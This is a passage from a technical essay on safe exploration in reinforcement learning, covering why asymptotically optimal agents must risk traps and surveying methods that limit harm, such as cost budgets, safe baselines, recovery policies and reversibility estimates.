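Asymptotic optimality is still hard to achieve. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presented the first agent to achieve the strong version in all computable environments. The agent, Inq, is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

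The theorem also requires the "No Heaven" assumption that the agent's value never approaches 1 in the real environment, because no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. The agent can still receive the maximum reward any number of times.

Finally, the theorem needs a definition of when an event is still possible. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring, and following some policy from there for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least a fixed probability, ε. Otherwise, it has become inaccessible. For example, a robot's destruction is accessible if the robot keeps returning to the top of a staircase, where the policy "step forward" would destroy it with a probability of at least 0.001 (ε). If someone installs a permanent gate and the robot has no other way to destroy itself, its destruction becomes inaccessible.

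### Why the agent can never stop trying

Suppose the robot has stepped off the landing 1,000 times without gaining anything, and never does so again, although it keeps returning to the top of the stairs. Cohen and colleagues show that it can't be strongly asymptotically optimal:

1. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the robot steps off for the 1,001st time. From then on, it pays the maximum reward forever. A program could calculate this environment too, so the robot must eventually do well in it.
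2. The robot never takes the 1,001st step, so it observes the same things in both environments and behaves the same way in both.
3. In the second environment, a value of 1 is available every time the robot stands at the top of the stairs. By the No Heaven assumption, the robot's own value stays clearly below 1, so the gap never shrinks to zero.
4. This contradicts the guarantee, so the robot must step off again. The same argument applies to the 1,002nd time, and to every time after that.

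The argument extends to longer sequences of actions. If the robot began a three-step sequence infinitely often but completed it only 1,000 times, it would repeatedly be one step away from the maximum reward in some other environment. Cohen and colleagues call the result the "Try Everything" Lemma. In any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, the agent must carry out every policy a program could specify, for any finite number of steps, infinitely often.

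Even if the agent thinks the jackpot is unlikely, the guarantee has to hold in the environment that contains it. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

The theorem follows quickly from the lemma. If destruction stays accessible, the agent follows the risky policy infinitely often, and each attempt has at least probability ε of destroying it. Its chance of surviving n attempts is therefore at most

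(1 − ε)ⁿ,

which falls to zero as n grows. If ε is 0.001, the agent has about a 90% chance of surviving 100 independent attempts, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000, and a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000. The attempts don't have to be independent for the bound to hold, provided the risk is at least ε each time, whatever happened before.

The weak version of asymptotic optimality leads to a similar result, but only for situations that keep occurring a positive fraction of the time. A situation that arises at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on recurs forever, but the result does not cover it because the fraction of steps at which it occurs shrinks to zero.

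The proof also applies to events other than destruction, such as "the robot breaks the vase" or "the robot injures a bystander". Each must either happen or become inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes.

### What the theorem leaves open

The second outcome, "incapacitated", can include agents that have lost no ability. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which can't destroy itself and is no less capable for it. They have in mind advanced agents in the real world, which would usually lose a great deal of ability if they lost every means of self-destruction. But a robot in a well-padded room could also count as incapacitated from the start, and its designers may want it to be.

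Destruction can also count as inaccessible even if it is possible at every attempt. Suppose the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, and the risk halves with each further attempt. The risk eventually falls below any fixed ε, and the agent has about a 99.8% chance of surviving infinitely many attempts. So an agent could in principle try everything and survive if its surroundings became safer quickly enough.

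The theorem also gives no timescale. As Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2019, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t will explore infinitely often, though less and less frequently. This schedule is too simple to work in every computable environment, but it shows how slow exploration can be. If the agent explored only by trying an action with a 0.1% risk, it would average about 14 attempts in its first million steps and have a 98.6% chance of surviving them. It would need more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ steps to average 5,000 attempts.

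In practice, such agents may come to harm much sooner. Cohen and colleagues tested three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, in a 10 by 10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Other cells contained dispensers that often gave a reward of 1. The agents' models allowed for traps, but the agents still explored until they fell into them. An agent called Mentee, which left exploration to a mentor that knew where the traps were, outperformed all three. The experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is, because it used approximate versions of the agents that planned only six steps ahead, and the results were averaged over only 20 runs.

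### The consequences of assuming ergodicity

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic (free of traps), so the agent can try everything any number of times.

Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), distinguishes two versions of the assumption. In a strictly ergodic environment, the agent eventually gets from any state to any other under every policy. A "weakly communicating" environment requires only that at least one policy gets it there, which is enough to rule out traps. An open room can be weakly communicating without being strictly ergodic, because a robot whose policy is to stand still will never reach the other side.

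Researchers have a good mathematical reason for ruling out traps. They often judge an agent by its regret, which is the reward it loses by not following the best policy from the beginning. Suppose an agent must choose between two identical doors. One leads to a reward of 1 per step forever, the other leads to a reward of 0, and the agent can't go back. Whatever method the agent uses, at least one arrangement of the doors gives it at least a 50% chance of choosing the wrong one. Its expected regret is then at least 500 after 1,000 steps and keeps growing at the same rate. Theorists therefore need some assumption about traps before they can prove that regret grows slowly.

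*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) notes that only the simplest applications satisfy the usual assumptions that the environment is ergodic and that the agent visits every state infinitely often. Its regret result instead assumes "recoverability", which requires, roughly, that early mistakes eventually stop affecting how much reward the agent can get. This assumption is more general, but the two doors still violate it.

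Cohen and colleagues object that assuming ergodicity is riskier than most simplifications. An algorithm designed for noise that follows a bell curve often does only slightly worse when the noise has another shape. But an algorithm designed for an environment without traps doesn't account for the mistakes it can't undo. Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in ergodic environments fall into traps when traps exist. The theorem shows that this can also happen to an agent that only has to do as well as possible from wherever it ends up.

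Resets can make the assumption true in simulation, but the same method can fail on a real robot. Testing over many short runs can hide the difference. The tutorial *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that the average reward over many runs can differ from the average over one long run. It compares a risky route with a slower one that lets a robot operate indefinitely.

For example, suppose a shortcut gives a reward of 2 for each completed trip but has a 1% chance per trip of wrecking the robot, while the safe route always gives 1. Over 10 trips, the shortcut yields about 19 on average, compared with 10 on the safe route, so a designer who ran only this short test would choose the shortcut. Over 1,000 trips, the shortcut yields only about 198 on average, compared with 1,000 on the safe route.

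### Why a Bayesian agent may stop exploring

The theorem doesn't apply to every agent that maximises reward. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a prior, a probability for each environment it might be in. It updates these probabilities as it observes more, and chooses the actions with the highest expected value under its current beliefs. The best-known example is AIXI, which considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. No computer could run it exactly. AIXI explores only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss, so it may stop exploring altogether.

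Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives no reward before some unknown step i, and a reward of 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to its rewards starting at step i. A reward counts for 90% as much as the same reward one step earlier.

At step 0, there is a probability of 1/4 that action 1 already pays. If it does, the agent can use it forever, for a value of 1. If not, the agent loses one step's reward and can return to action 0, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Trying action 1 once is therefore worth

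0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

which is more than the 0.5 from never trying it. The agent should explore.

Now suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and receives nothing. This rules out every start date up to step 100, and the probability that action 1 will never pay rises to 102/103. Even if action 1 paid forever in every remaining case, another try would be worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455.

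That is less than 0.5, so the agent goes back to action 0. Taking action 0 gives it no information about action 1, so its beliefs stay the same and it never tries action 1 again. If action 1 starts giving reward at step 150, the agent will miss half the available reward forever. So the agent is not asymptotically optimal, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour, given what happens to agents that never stop. But the agent in the example stopped because trying action 1 meant losing some reward, and neither action was dangerous. An agent with different beliefs might stop before it had learned anything useful, or confidently enter a trap. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues describe a result showing that a bad enough prior can make a Bayesian agent follow almost any policy, however poor, as long as that policy yields some reward.

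*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) likewise says that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or is steered into them. The paper concludes that an agent in a fully general environment can't guarantee its own safety and needs some outside guidance. Bayes-optimality therefore offers a way around the theorem, but the agent's safety still depends on its prior.

### Agents that seek only information

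Knowledge-seeking agents are the closest theoretical counterpart to the curious agents in earlier sections. They consider many possible environments, as AIXI does, but they receive no outside reward. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its whole world, without a teacher.

That first version maximised the entropy of what it would observe, which works only in environments without randomness. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that noise distracts such an agent from working out which environment it is in. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) replaced entropy with information gain. They report that the new agent doesn't treat noise as information and "avoids taking actions leading to inescapable traps".

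A knowledge-seeking agent can have a reason to avoid a trap even though it has no concept of harm. In Muehlhauser's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explains that an agent rewarded for accurate predictions might jump into a trap where every observation is the same, because it could then predict perfectly. A knowledge-seeking agent would give the trap no value, because it would have nothing left to learn there. Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, so in principle it might learn about a trap from a distance if its other experience pointed clearly enough to the trap's existence.

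Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider agents that can die because the environment can change their code. They argue that a knowledge-seeking agent would try to survive to keep learning, and that the threat of death would make it "somewhat more timorous". But an agent that values only survival would stop exploring in some environments. If one action deleted the agent's code for a single step, the agent would eventually give up that action for good, so it would never find out whether the action had become harmless. Ring and Orseau present these as informal arguments rather than theorems.

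The theorem of Cohen and colleagues doesn't directly cover knowledge-seeking agents, because its proof depends on an environment that gives the maximum reward forever. An agent with finite initial uncertainty has only a finite amount of information to gain, so no environment can supply information at a constant rate forever.

But avoiding traps in this sense falls well short of safety. The agent can avoid a trap only if it already suspects that an action leads to one, and it may have no way to find out except by trying. The agent may also only postpone the risk. Suppose a button has a 5% chance of destroying the agent and otherwise gives it 2 bits of information, while the agent can safely learn 100 bits elsewhere. Pressing the button first yields an expected 0.95 × (2 + 100) = 96.9 bits, which is less than the 100 bits the agent can get by leaving it alone. Once the agent has gathered those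 100 bits, pressing the button yields an expected 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 more bits and leaving it alone yields none, so a patient agent would press the button last.

Such an agent might also break a vase to find out how the pieces scatter. Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable design for artificial general intelligence, mainly because it wouldn't deceive itself by tampering with its own inputs. This is a reason to expect that the agent would pursue its goal as designed, but it doesn't show that the goal is safe.

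### What applies to explorers with a finite budget

The Try Everything Lemma doesn't show that an objective-agnostic explorer must repeat every action forever, because such an explorer has no outside reward to maximise and, in practice, stops after a limited number of steps. The reward-free exploration method of Jin and colleagues, for example, assumes that the odds of each outcome stay the same however many times the agent tries an action. A finite number of attempts is therefore enough to estimate those odds, and the agent can then stop.

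The two results have a similar structure. An asymptotically optimal agent must repeat an action because the next attempt could have any outcome, and a reward-free explorer must visit a state because the reward it is given later could be anything. Both guarantees cover so many possibilities that the agent can't leave out dangerous actions or states.

The survival bound still applies, because it doesn't depend on why the agent makes each attempt. In the earlier example with 100 states, the guarantee meant that each data-collection episode had at least a 1 in 8,000 chance of entering the hazard. If each entry had a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving a million episodes would be at most about 29%, not counting the risks it ran while learning its policies. With only 10,000 episodes, the upper limit is about 99%, so running few enough episodes can offer real protection.

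Having a limited number of steps also affects when it makes sense for an agent to enter a trap. *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (2025) studies agents that have a fixed number of steps to learn how their actions affect the environment. An agent in a state it can't leave has less control over what it learns next, so it should avoid certain states at certain times. As in the earlier ledge example, the agent loses less by getting trapped when it has fewer steps left.

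## How safe is exploration when the dangerous states are labelled?

An agent can learn to keep its visits to labelled dangerous states within a chosen limit. To stay within that limit from the first step of learning, it also needs a safe place or a safe policy to start from, and some way to judge actions it hasn't tried.

### Covering a room within a budget

In the basic version, designers supply a cost function and a budget, d, for each episode. Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, short for constrained entropy maximisation, set the agent this problem:

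maximise state entropy, subject to expected total cost per episode ≤ d.

Take the earlier room with ten states, one of them hazardous. Suppose each step in the hazard costs 1 and an episode lasts 100 steps. A budget of 5 then limits the hazard to 5% of the agent's time. The agent scores best if it uses the whole 5% and divides the rest evenly among the nine safe states, which gives

−0.05 ln 0.05 − 0.95 ln(0.95/9) = 2.286 nats.

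For comparison, even coverage scores 2.303 and avoiding the hazard scores 2.197, so the loss is small in an open room.

The loss is much larger if the agent must cross the hazard to reach some of the safe states. Suppose four of the safe states, including the starting point, are on one side of the hazard and five are on the other. If the agent may enter the hazard for one step per episode, it can spend 11 steps in each safe state and still score 2.231. If it may never enter, it can reach only four states, and its maximum score is ln 4, or 1.386.

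| Share of time in the hazard | Entropy if the agent can go around it | Entropy if it is the only path |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (even coverage) | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| 5% | 2.286 | 2.286 |
| 1% | 2.231 | 2.231 |
| 0% | 2.197 | 1.386 |

Compared with even coverage, a complete ban loses 0.105 nats in the open room and 0.916 nats when the hazard is the only path. Most of the second loss comes from removing the last permitted step.

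### The price of harm

Yang and Spaan enforce the budget with a Lagrange multiplier, ω, which acts as a price on each unit of harm. The agent maximises

state entropy − ω × (expected cost − d).

In the open room, if the agent spends a share h of its time in the hazard, increasing that share raises the entropy at a rate of ln((1 − h)/(9h)). At 5%, the rate is about 0.75 nats per unit of share, or 0.0075 nats for each extra step in a 100-step episode. A penalty of 0.0075 per step in the hazard therefore makes 5% the agent's best choice. Holding the agent to 1% takes a penalty of 0.024. The required penalty grows without limit as the share approaches zero, so no fixed penalty will make an entropy-maximising agent avoid the hazard altogether. Designers who want a complete ban have to block the actions that lead into the hazard.

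Nobody has to know the right price in advance. After each batch of episodes, the method updates it:

ω ← max(0, ω + λ × (average cost − d)),

where λ sets the size of the adjustment. If λ is 0.0005 and the agent averages 10 hazardous steps against a budget of 5, the price rises by 0.0025. If the average later drops to 3, the price falls by 0.001. The price therefore goes up only after the agent has overspent, so the method offers no protection at the start of training.

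Yang and Spaan tested this in five simulated environments, including a room with a hazard in the middle and two tasks from Safety Gym. MEPOL, which maximises entropy without a cost limit, explored most widely but exceeded the limit set for the other methods and covered the unsafe areas too. Two other methods with a cost limit learned safe policies but often left much of the safe area unexplored. Only the new method's final policy stayed within the limit and explored well.

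The researchers then used the finished explorers to guide agents that had a task. The unconstrained explorer helped an agent earn high rewards quickly, but did not make it clearly safer than one that learned from scratch. An overly cautious explorer kept the agent safe, but made it perform worse than it would have without help. The new method's explorer helped an agent earn high rewards quickly and kept training safe. So an explorer that covers too little can prepare an agent poorly for later tasks, even if it never does harm.

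### Staying within the limit from the first episode

No method can guarantee the safety of an agent that knows nothing, as the example of the two identical doors shows. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) therefore assumes that the agent starts with a safe baseline policy, such as an existing set of driving rules, and that it knows the cost function but not the effects of its actions.

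They scale costs so that an episode's total is at most 1. The agent must keep every policy it runs at or below an expected cost of τ, and the baseline policy's cost must be below τ by at least a margin κ. Their algorithm, SWEET, works as follows:

1. Run the baseline policy and use the results to estimate where each action leads.
2. For each other policy, estimate its cost and add an upper bound on the error in that estimate.
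3. Rule out every policy for which this sum exceeds τ. If the estimates are still too rough even for the baseline, keep running the baseline.
4. Of the policies that remain, run the one with the largest possible error, since it has the most to teach the agent.
5. Stop when even that policy's possible error is small.

Suppose τ is 0.10 and the baseline has a cost of 0.04. A policy with an estimated cost of 0.03 and a possible error of 0.20 could have a true cost of 0.23, which is above τ, so the agent can't run it yet. Once more data from safer policies cuts the possible error to 0.05, the policy's cost is at most 0.08, and the agent may try it.

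With high probability, this procedure never breaks the limit during exploration. Afterwards the agent can plan for any reward, and for a new cost function and limit. But the limit applies to a policy's average cost, so an agent with "zero constraint violation" can still enter a hazard. In the example, a policy that follows the baseline in 15 episodes out of 16 and does the worst possible thing in the other has an average cost of exactly 0.10. The proof relies on such mixtures. Because the later limit may be different, the agent has to learn enough about every policy, including those that would break the current limit if it ran them in every episode.

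The claim in the paper's title also needs qualifying. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reward-free exploration without a safety limit needs about HS²A/ε² episodes when rewards are scaled in the same way. If only the exploration has to be safe, Huang and colleagues prove that

(HS²A/Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

episodes are enough, where Δ is the gap between τ and the lowest cost any policy can achieve. The number of episodes grows with the number of states, actions and steps exactly as before, and this is the sense in which safety is nearly free. But Δ can't be larger than τ. With a limit of 0.10, the factor 1/Δ² is at least 100, and with a limit of 0.001 it is at least a million. These are upper bounds, so the true requirement may be lower. Still, the guarantee is weakest for the hazards that matter most, where designers would want a very small limit.

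Later work still assumes a safe baseline policy. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent explores before anyone has specified how to weigh its several objectives. In one version, the agent starts without knowing the cost of its safe policy, so it runs that policy repeatedly to estimate the cost before exploring. With high probability, every policy it runs is safe.

### Counting harm at every step

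A limit on an episode's total cost lets safe steps offset dangerous ones. If the limit averages 0.1 per step, a robot that takes nine steps at zero cost and one at a cost of 1 stays within the limit, even if that one step was a fall.

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, count harm separately at each step. If a state's cost is c(s), being there adds

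max(c(s) − τ, 0)

to the total violation, where τ is now the limit for a single state. The fall in the example would add 0.9, and the nine safe steps would take nothing off.

Their agent also looks ahead. A self-driving car going too fast to stop may not have hit anything yet, but every action open to it could end in a crash. Xiong and colleagues call such a state "potentially unsafe". The agent works backwards from the states it believes are unsafe, marks any state in which every action might lead to one, and repeats this for each earlier step. It then picks the most informative action that avoids all the marked states.

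The agent needs no safe baseline, only a starting point from which some policy could avoid every unsafe state. The price is that it learns about danger by meeting it. It treats states as safe until noisy cost readings show otherwise, and it assumes an action can't lead somewhere until it has seen this happen. The bound on total violation during exploration is, up to constants and logarithms,

S²AH² + √(ST),

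where T is the total number of steps. The second term grows more slowly than T, so the average harm per step eventually approaches zero. The first term covers surprises, when an action leads somewhere it has never led before.

In the running example of 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, a million episodes contain 20 million steps. The first term of the bound is 16 million and the second is about 45,000, so the bound doesn't rule out harm on most steps. The real total should be far lower when each action has only a few possible results. Even so, the formula is of little use for predicting how safe the early episodes will be.

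Xiong and colleagues also prove that agents learning to maximise a reward under the same conditions cannot avoid all harm. Any algorithm that reliably learns to earn near-optimal rewards must, in some environment, accumulate violation of the order of √(ST). For explorers without a reward, they prove only the upper bound. The number of episodes these explorers need has the same leading term as for the unconstrained method they built on, so here too the safety requirement adds little to the amount of data needed.

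A total that grows slowly may be good enough when the hazard scratches the paint, but designers would need a safe baseline or some other prior knowledge when it destroys the robot.

### Expanding from known safe ground

A designer may know some safe states without having a safe policy. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) introduces SafeMDP, an algorithm that explores outwards from a small set of safe states. It assumes that each state has a safety score, which must stay above a threshold, and that similar states have similar scores.

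Suppose a rover's safety score is at least 8 where it stands, places scoring 5 or more are safe, and the score can change by at most 2 per metre. Everywhere within 1.5 metres must be safe. The rover can drive to the edge of that area, take another measurement and extend the area. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each place an estimated score and a margin of error, and always judges safety by the low end of that margin.

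The rover may enter a state only if the state's score is safe and the rover can reach it through safe states and get back. Among these states, it picks the most uncertain one that could enlarge the safe area. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, without entering an unsafe state.

They tested it in simulation on a height map of a real piece of Mars, 120 by 70 metres. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the researchers set the limit at 25 to be careful. The area had a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. They ran each method for 525 rounds or until it attempted something unsafe:

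- **SafeMDP** explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach.
- **Without the check for a way back**, the rover soon got stuck.
- **Without the slope limit**, it crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move.
- **With random moves**, it also attempted an unsafe move.
- **Without a preference for states that enlarge the safe area**, it stayed safe but explored only a small part.

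The test shows why an agent needs to check for traps separately from labelled dangers, because going down into the crater broke no slope rule. However, the researchers tuned the model to this terrain and used a narrower margin of error than their proof requires, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover the result. The method also assumes that the rover knows exactly where each move will take it.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses the same kind of problem and still assumes a safe starting set and a known limit on how quickly safety can change from one state to the next.

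### How far can safe exploration reach?

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) ask how large the safe area can become in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. They define a feasible zone as a set of states and actions from which the agent can stay safe forever, even if everything it is unsure about turns out badly. A better model of the environment enlarges the zone by ruling out some bad possibilities. The agent can then collect more data, which improves the model.

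For example, suppose a robot near a ledge knows only that a step moves it between 0 and 30 cm, so it can't safely step forward from 25 cm away. It practises further back and finds that each step moves it 10 cm. If the floor can't change much over a short distance, the robot might conclude that a step near the edge will move it between 8 and 12 cm. It can then safely step forward from 25 cm away, and the data from that step may narrow the range again.

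The process stops at an equilibrium, when the zone can't grow without a better model and the model can't improve without a larger zone. The researchers prove that their method never shrinks the zone. In simulated control tasks, the method reached equilibrium within a few rounds without breaking any constraints.

But the equilibrium can be smaller than the area that is safe. Some places may stay forbidden because the agent can't learn from inside the zone whether they are safe. If a second safe area lies beyond a dangerous strip, the agent will probably never get there unless somebody carries it. The paper also proves that the zone can't grow unless data from inside it gives some information about what lies outside. A landmine under ordinary grass violates this condition, because the safe ground around it gives no hint that it is there.

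*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to harder problems. The agent learns a model that tracks its own uncertainty. It is optimistic about that uncertainty when it decides what to explore and pessimistic when it checks for safety. The agent provably stays safe while learning if the environment and the constraints are regular enough, but the proof applies to an idealised algorithm. There is also a practical version that works from camera images, and the evidence that it is safe comes from simulated benchmarks.

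### Handing control to a safer policy

Another approach lets a bold policy explore and keeps a cautious one ready to take over. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent keeps a running total of the safety penalties it has incurred in the episode, together with a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would add from there. If the limit is 10, the agent has accumulated 4 and the cautious policy might add 5, the agent can keep exploring. Once the sum would exceed 10, the cautious policy takes over. The agent tries potentially unsafe behaviour only inside its learned model of the world. With high probability, every real episode stays within the limit.

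In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues train a cautious policy, called the guide, in a laboratory or simulator where unsafe actions do no lasting harm. The guide has no task and is rewarded for moving as far as possible at each step, subject to a cost limit. When a real task arrives, a second policy, called the student, starts each episode. As soon as the student incurs a cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends. The student also earns a bonus for imitating the guide, and the bonus is larger while the student is unsafe.

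The researchers tested this on three Safety Gym navigation tasks with up to eight hazards. This method stayed within the limit throughout training on the task, and the only other method that did relied on an expert already trained for that task. Pre-training a single policy and then adapting it to the task did not keep it safe.

The guide steps in only after the first cost, which is acceptable when a hazard on the floor just takes away a point but too late when a hazard is fatal. The results also leave out any harm the guide did during its training. Yang and colleagues assume that the same things are dangerous in the laboratory and in the real world. If the cost function changes, the guide's training may be useless.

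In *Learning to Explore when Mistakes are Not Allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) try to intervene earlier. They first train a safety policy to return the system to a stable condition, such as a pole balanced upright, then train a second policy to reach goals throughout the environment. Several estimates predict how well the safety policy could recover from the current state. When the average of the worst 10% looks too risky, the safety policy takes over.

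The agent made at most 27 mistakes per training run on a pole-balancing task and at most 7 on a simulated drone. Some runs had none. An ordinary method made far more mistakes, but it learned to reach about 98% of the goals on the pole task, while the safer method reached 70%. The two did almost equally well on the drone. The researchers traced the remaining mistakes to gaps in the safety policy's training. In a failed run they examined, the policy's estimates disagreed strongly just before the mistake. The agent could in principle use that disagreement as a warning, but this version didn't.

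### Learning from catastrophes

An agent without a safe policy, a safe place or a simulator can still learn from its accidents if it remembers them. *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) found that a standard agent often forgets them. Once the agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, its new experience contains no examples of one. Its neural network gradually forgets the danger, its policy drifts back, and it repeats the mistake.

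Their remedy, intrinsic fear, needs a detector that recognises a catastrophe once it has happened. A second network, F, stores the states that came shortly before each catastrophe and learns to predict the chance that a new state will lead to one within a set number of steps. The agent then values an action as

reward + best future value − λ × F(next state),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 40 and the predicted chance is 0.1, the penalty is 4. Because F keeps training on the old accidents, the agent can be warned away without having to repeat them.

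When balancing a pole on a cart, a standard agent typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes, while the successful runs with intrinsic fear had a few hundred. Early warning mattered a lot. In unsuccessful runs, the network predicted danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to recover. On the Atari game Seaquest, the agent scored more points but died about as often as before, so a penalty doesn't necessarily make an agent safer when risks also bring rewards.

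These agents had a task, but designers could subtract the same penalty from a curiosity bonus. That might stop an agent from returning to a hazard it has already met, but it wouldn't prevent the first few hundred accidents. Lipton and colleagues also warn that the penalty may fail where a single action can cause a catastrophe from any state, because the agent then can't learn which states lead up to danger.

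### Is a cost function already a statement of values?

A sceptic could object that all these methods reintroduce values. The cost function defines harm, the budget sets how much harm is acceptable, and the Lagrange multiplier is the amount of coverage the designers will give up to prevent one more unit of it. Leaving something out of the cost function is also a judgement, as with the vase in Safety Gym that the robot can hit without penalty. An agent with such a limit is no longer fully objective-agnostic.

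The usual reply is that a short list of forbidden states is much easier to write than a task. An engineer can tell a robot to stay off the stairs without deciding what the robot is for. The same list can also serve many tasks. Yang and colleagues train their guide once and can reuse it for different students, and the record that SWEET collects can be used with any later reward.

The reply is convincing when the dangers are few and obvious, but even then the budget can be hard to set. It is much easier to say that a robot shouldn't bump into people than to say how many light bumps per thousand hours would be acceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) therefore treats both the cost function and the limit as things the agent may have to learn, in this case from people's preferences.

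Leaving a hazard off the list is a more serious problem for an explorer than for an agent with a task. A delivery robot may never go near the unlisted hazard, but a coverage-driven robot will, because it tries to visit the whole environment. The list therefore has to be more complete for an explorer, which weakens the claim that the list is the easier thing to write.

Designers can reduce this problem by listing what is safe and forbidding everything else until the agent has evidence about it, as SafeMDP does. If they forget to list a safe state, the robot explores less of its environment, but the omission doesn't destroy it. Somebody still has to choose what the agent measures, though. A rover that checks only the slope would drive onto flat, soft sand and sink.

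## Can exploration be constrained without saying which states are harmful?

Exploration can be only partly constrained without saying which states are harmful. Some rules need no list of hazards because they depend on how states connect, what an action changes or how predictable its results are. These rules can keep a rover out of a crater it couldn't leave. But most permit harm that leaves the agent's own options intact, and several discourage harmless changes.

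### Going only where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel let an agent explore only if it can probably get home again. They imagine recalling a robot at a random moment, perhaps because its fuel is low. The safety level, δ, is the lowest acceptable probability that the robot could then return:

probability of getting home after a recall ≥ δ.

In the earlier example, the policy that keeps a way home open with probability 0.8 is acceptable if δ is 0.8 but not if δ is 0.9. The rule always excludes the policy that ends in a dead end.

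One of their grid worlds shows where such a probability can come from. Each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. In one case, the way back from the square to the east runs through a square the agent hasn't seen. Only one of the five possible heights would block the route, so going east is safe with probability 0.8. With δ set to 1, the agent stays away, even though the exploration bonus is much higher there.

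The agent must also know which route leads back, as well as that one exists. If only one of two corridors leads home, each is equally likely to be the right one, and a robot must commit to one, it has a 0.5 chance of returning.

Checking the condition exactly is too slow for large environments, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter but faster test. Under this test, the agent plans with the average of all the environments it considers possible, but subtracts a penalty wherever it is unsure what a move will do.

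They tried this on a simulated rover in an area of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb only 5 degrees. Over 15,000 steps, they measured how much it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain:

| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No limit | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the strictest limit more than doubled what the rover learned. It learned most with the limit at 0.70, but that limit accepts up to a 30% chance of stranding it. The algorithm also replans after every step and treats the rover's current position as home, so small risks could add up over a long journey.

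The rule fails when the agent can get back but can't restore something it has damaged, as with the broken vase discussed earlier. The rule would allow a rover to crush a fragile rock formation, because the rover could still drive home.

### Learning which actions can't be undone

Moldovan and Abbeel's agent needs a set of possible environments to plan with. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) instead estimates reversibility from the order of events. It defines an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to the state the agent was in before it acted.

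To estimate this, they take pairs of observations from the same run, shuffle their order, and train a neural network to predict which came first. If an intact vase always comes before a broken one, something irreversible probably happened in between. If a robot wanders between two rooms, each room comes first about half the time. An action's score is the estimated chance that the old state comes after the new one, so it is 0 for breaking the vase and about 0.5 for changing rooms.

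Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that, under the agent's current policy, the true probability of returning is at most twice the score. A score of 0.01 therefore means that the agent will undo the action at most 2% of the time. But another policy might do better. To be sure that no policy can reliably undo the action within K steps, the score has to be below

ρᴷ/2,

where ρ is the lowest probability with which the agent tries any action. If ρ is 0.1, the threshold is 0.0005 for three steps and 1 in 20 billion for ten. In practice, the method can't distinguish an action that nothing can undo from one that takes ten particular moves to undo.

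Designers can use the reversibility score to penalize actions that are hard to reverse, though the agent can still take them for a large enough reward. Or they can block any action that scores below a threshold and have the agent choose again. In simple test environments, agents learned policies that never failed and had no side effects, without receiving the task reward. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* reports that the approach also improved performance in the puzzle game Sokoban. *Learning to Undo* (2025) uses the same estimate in place of outside labels.

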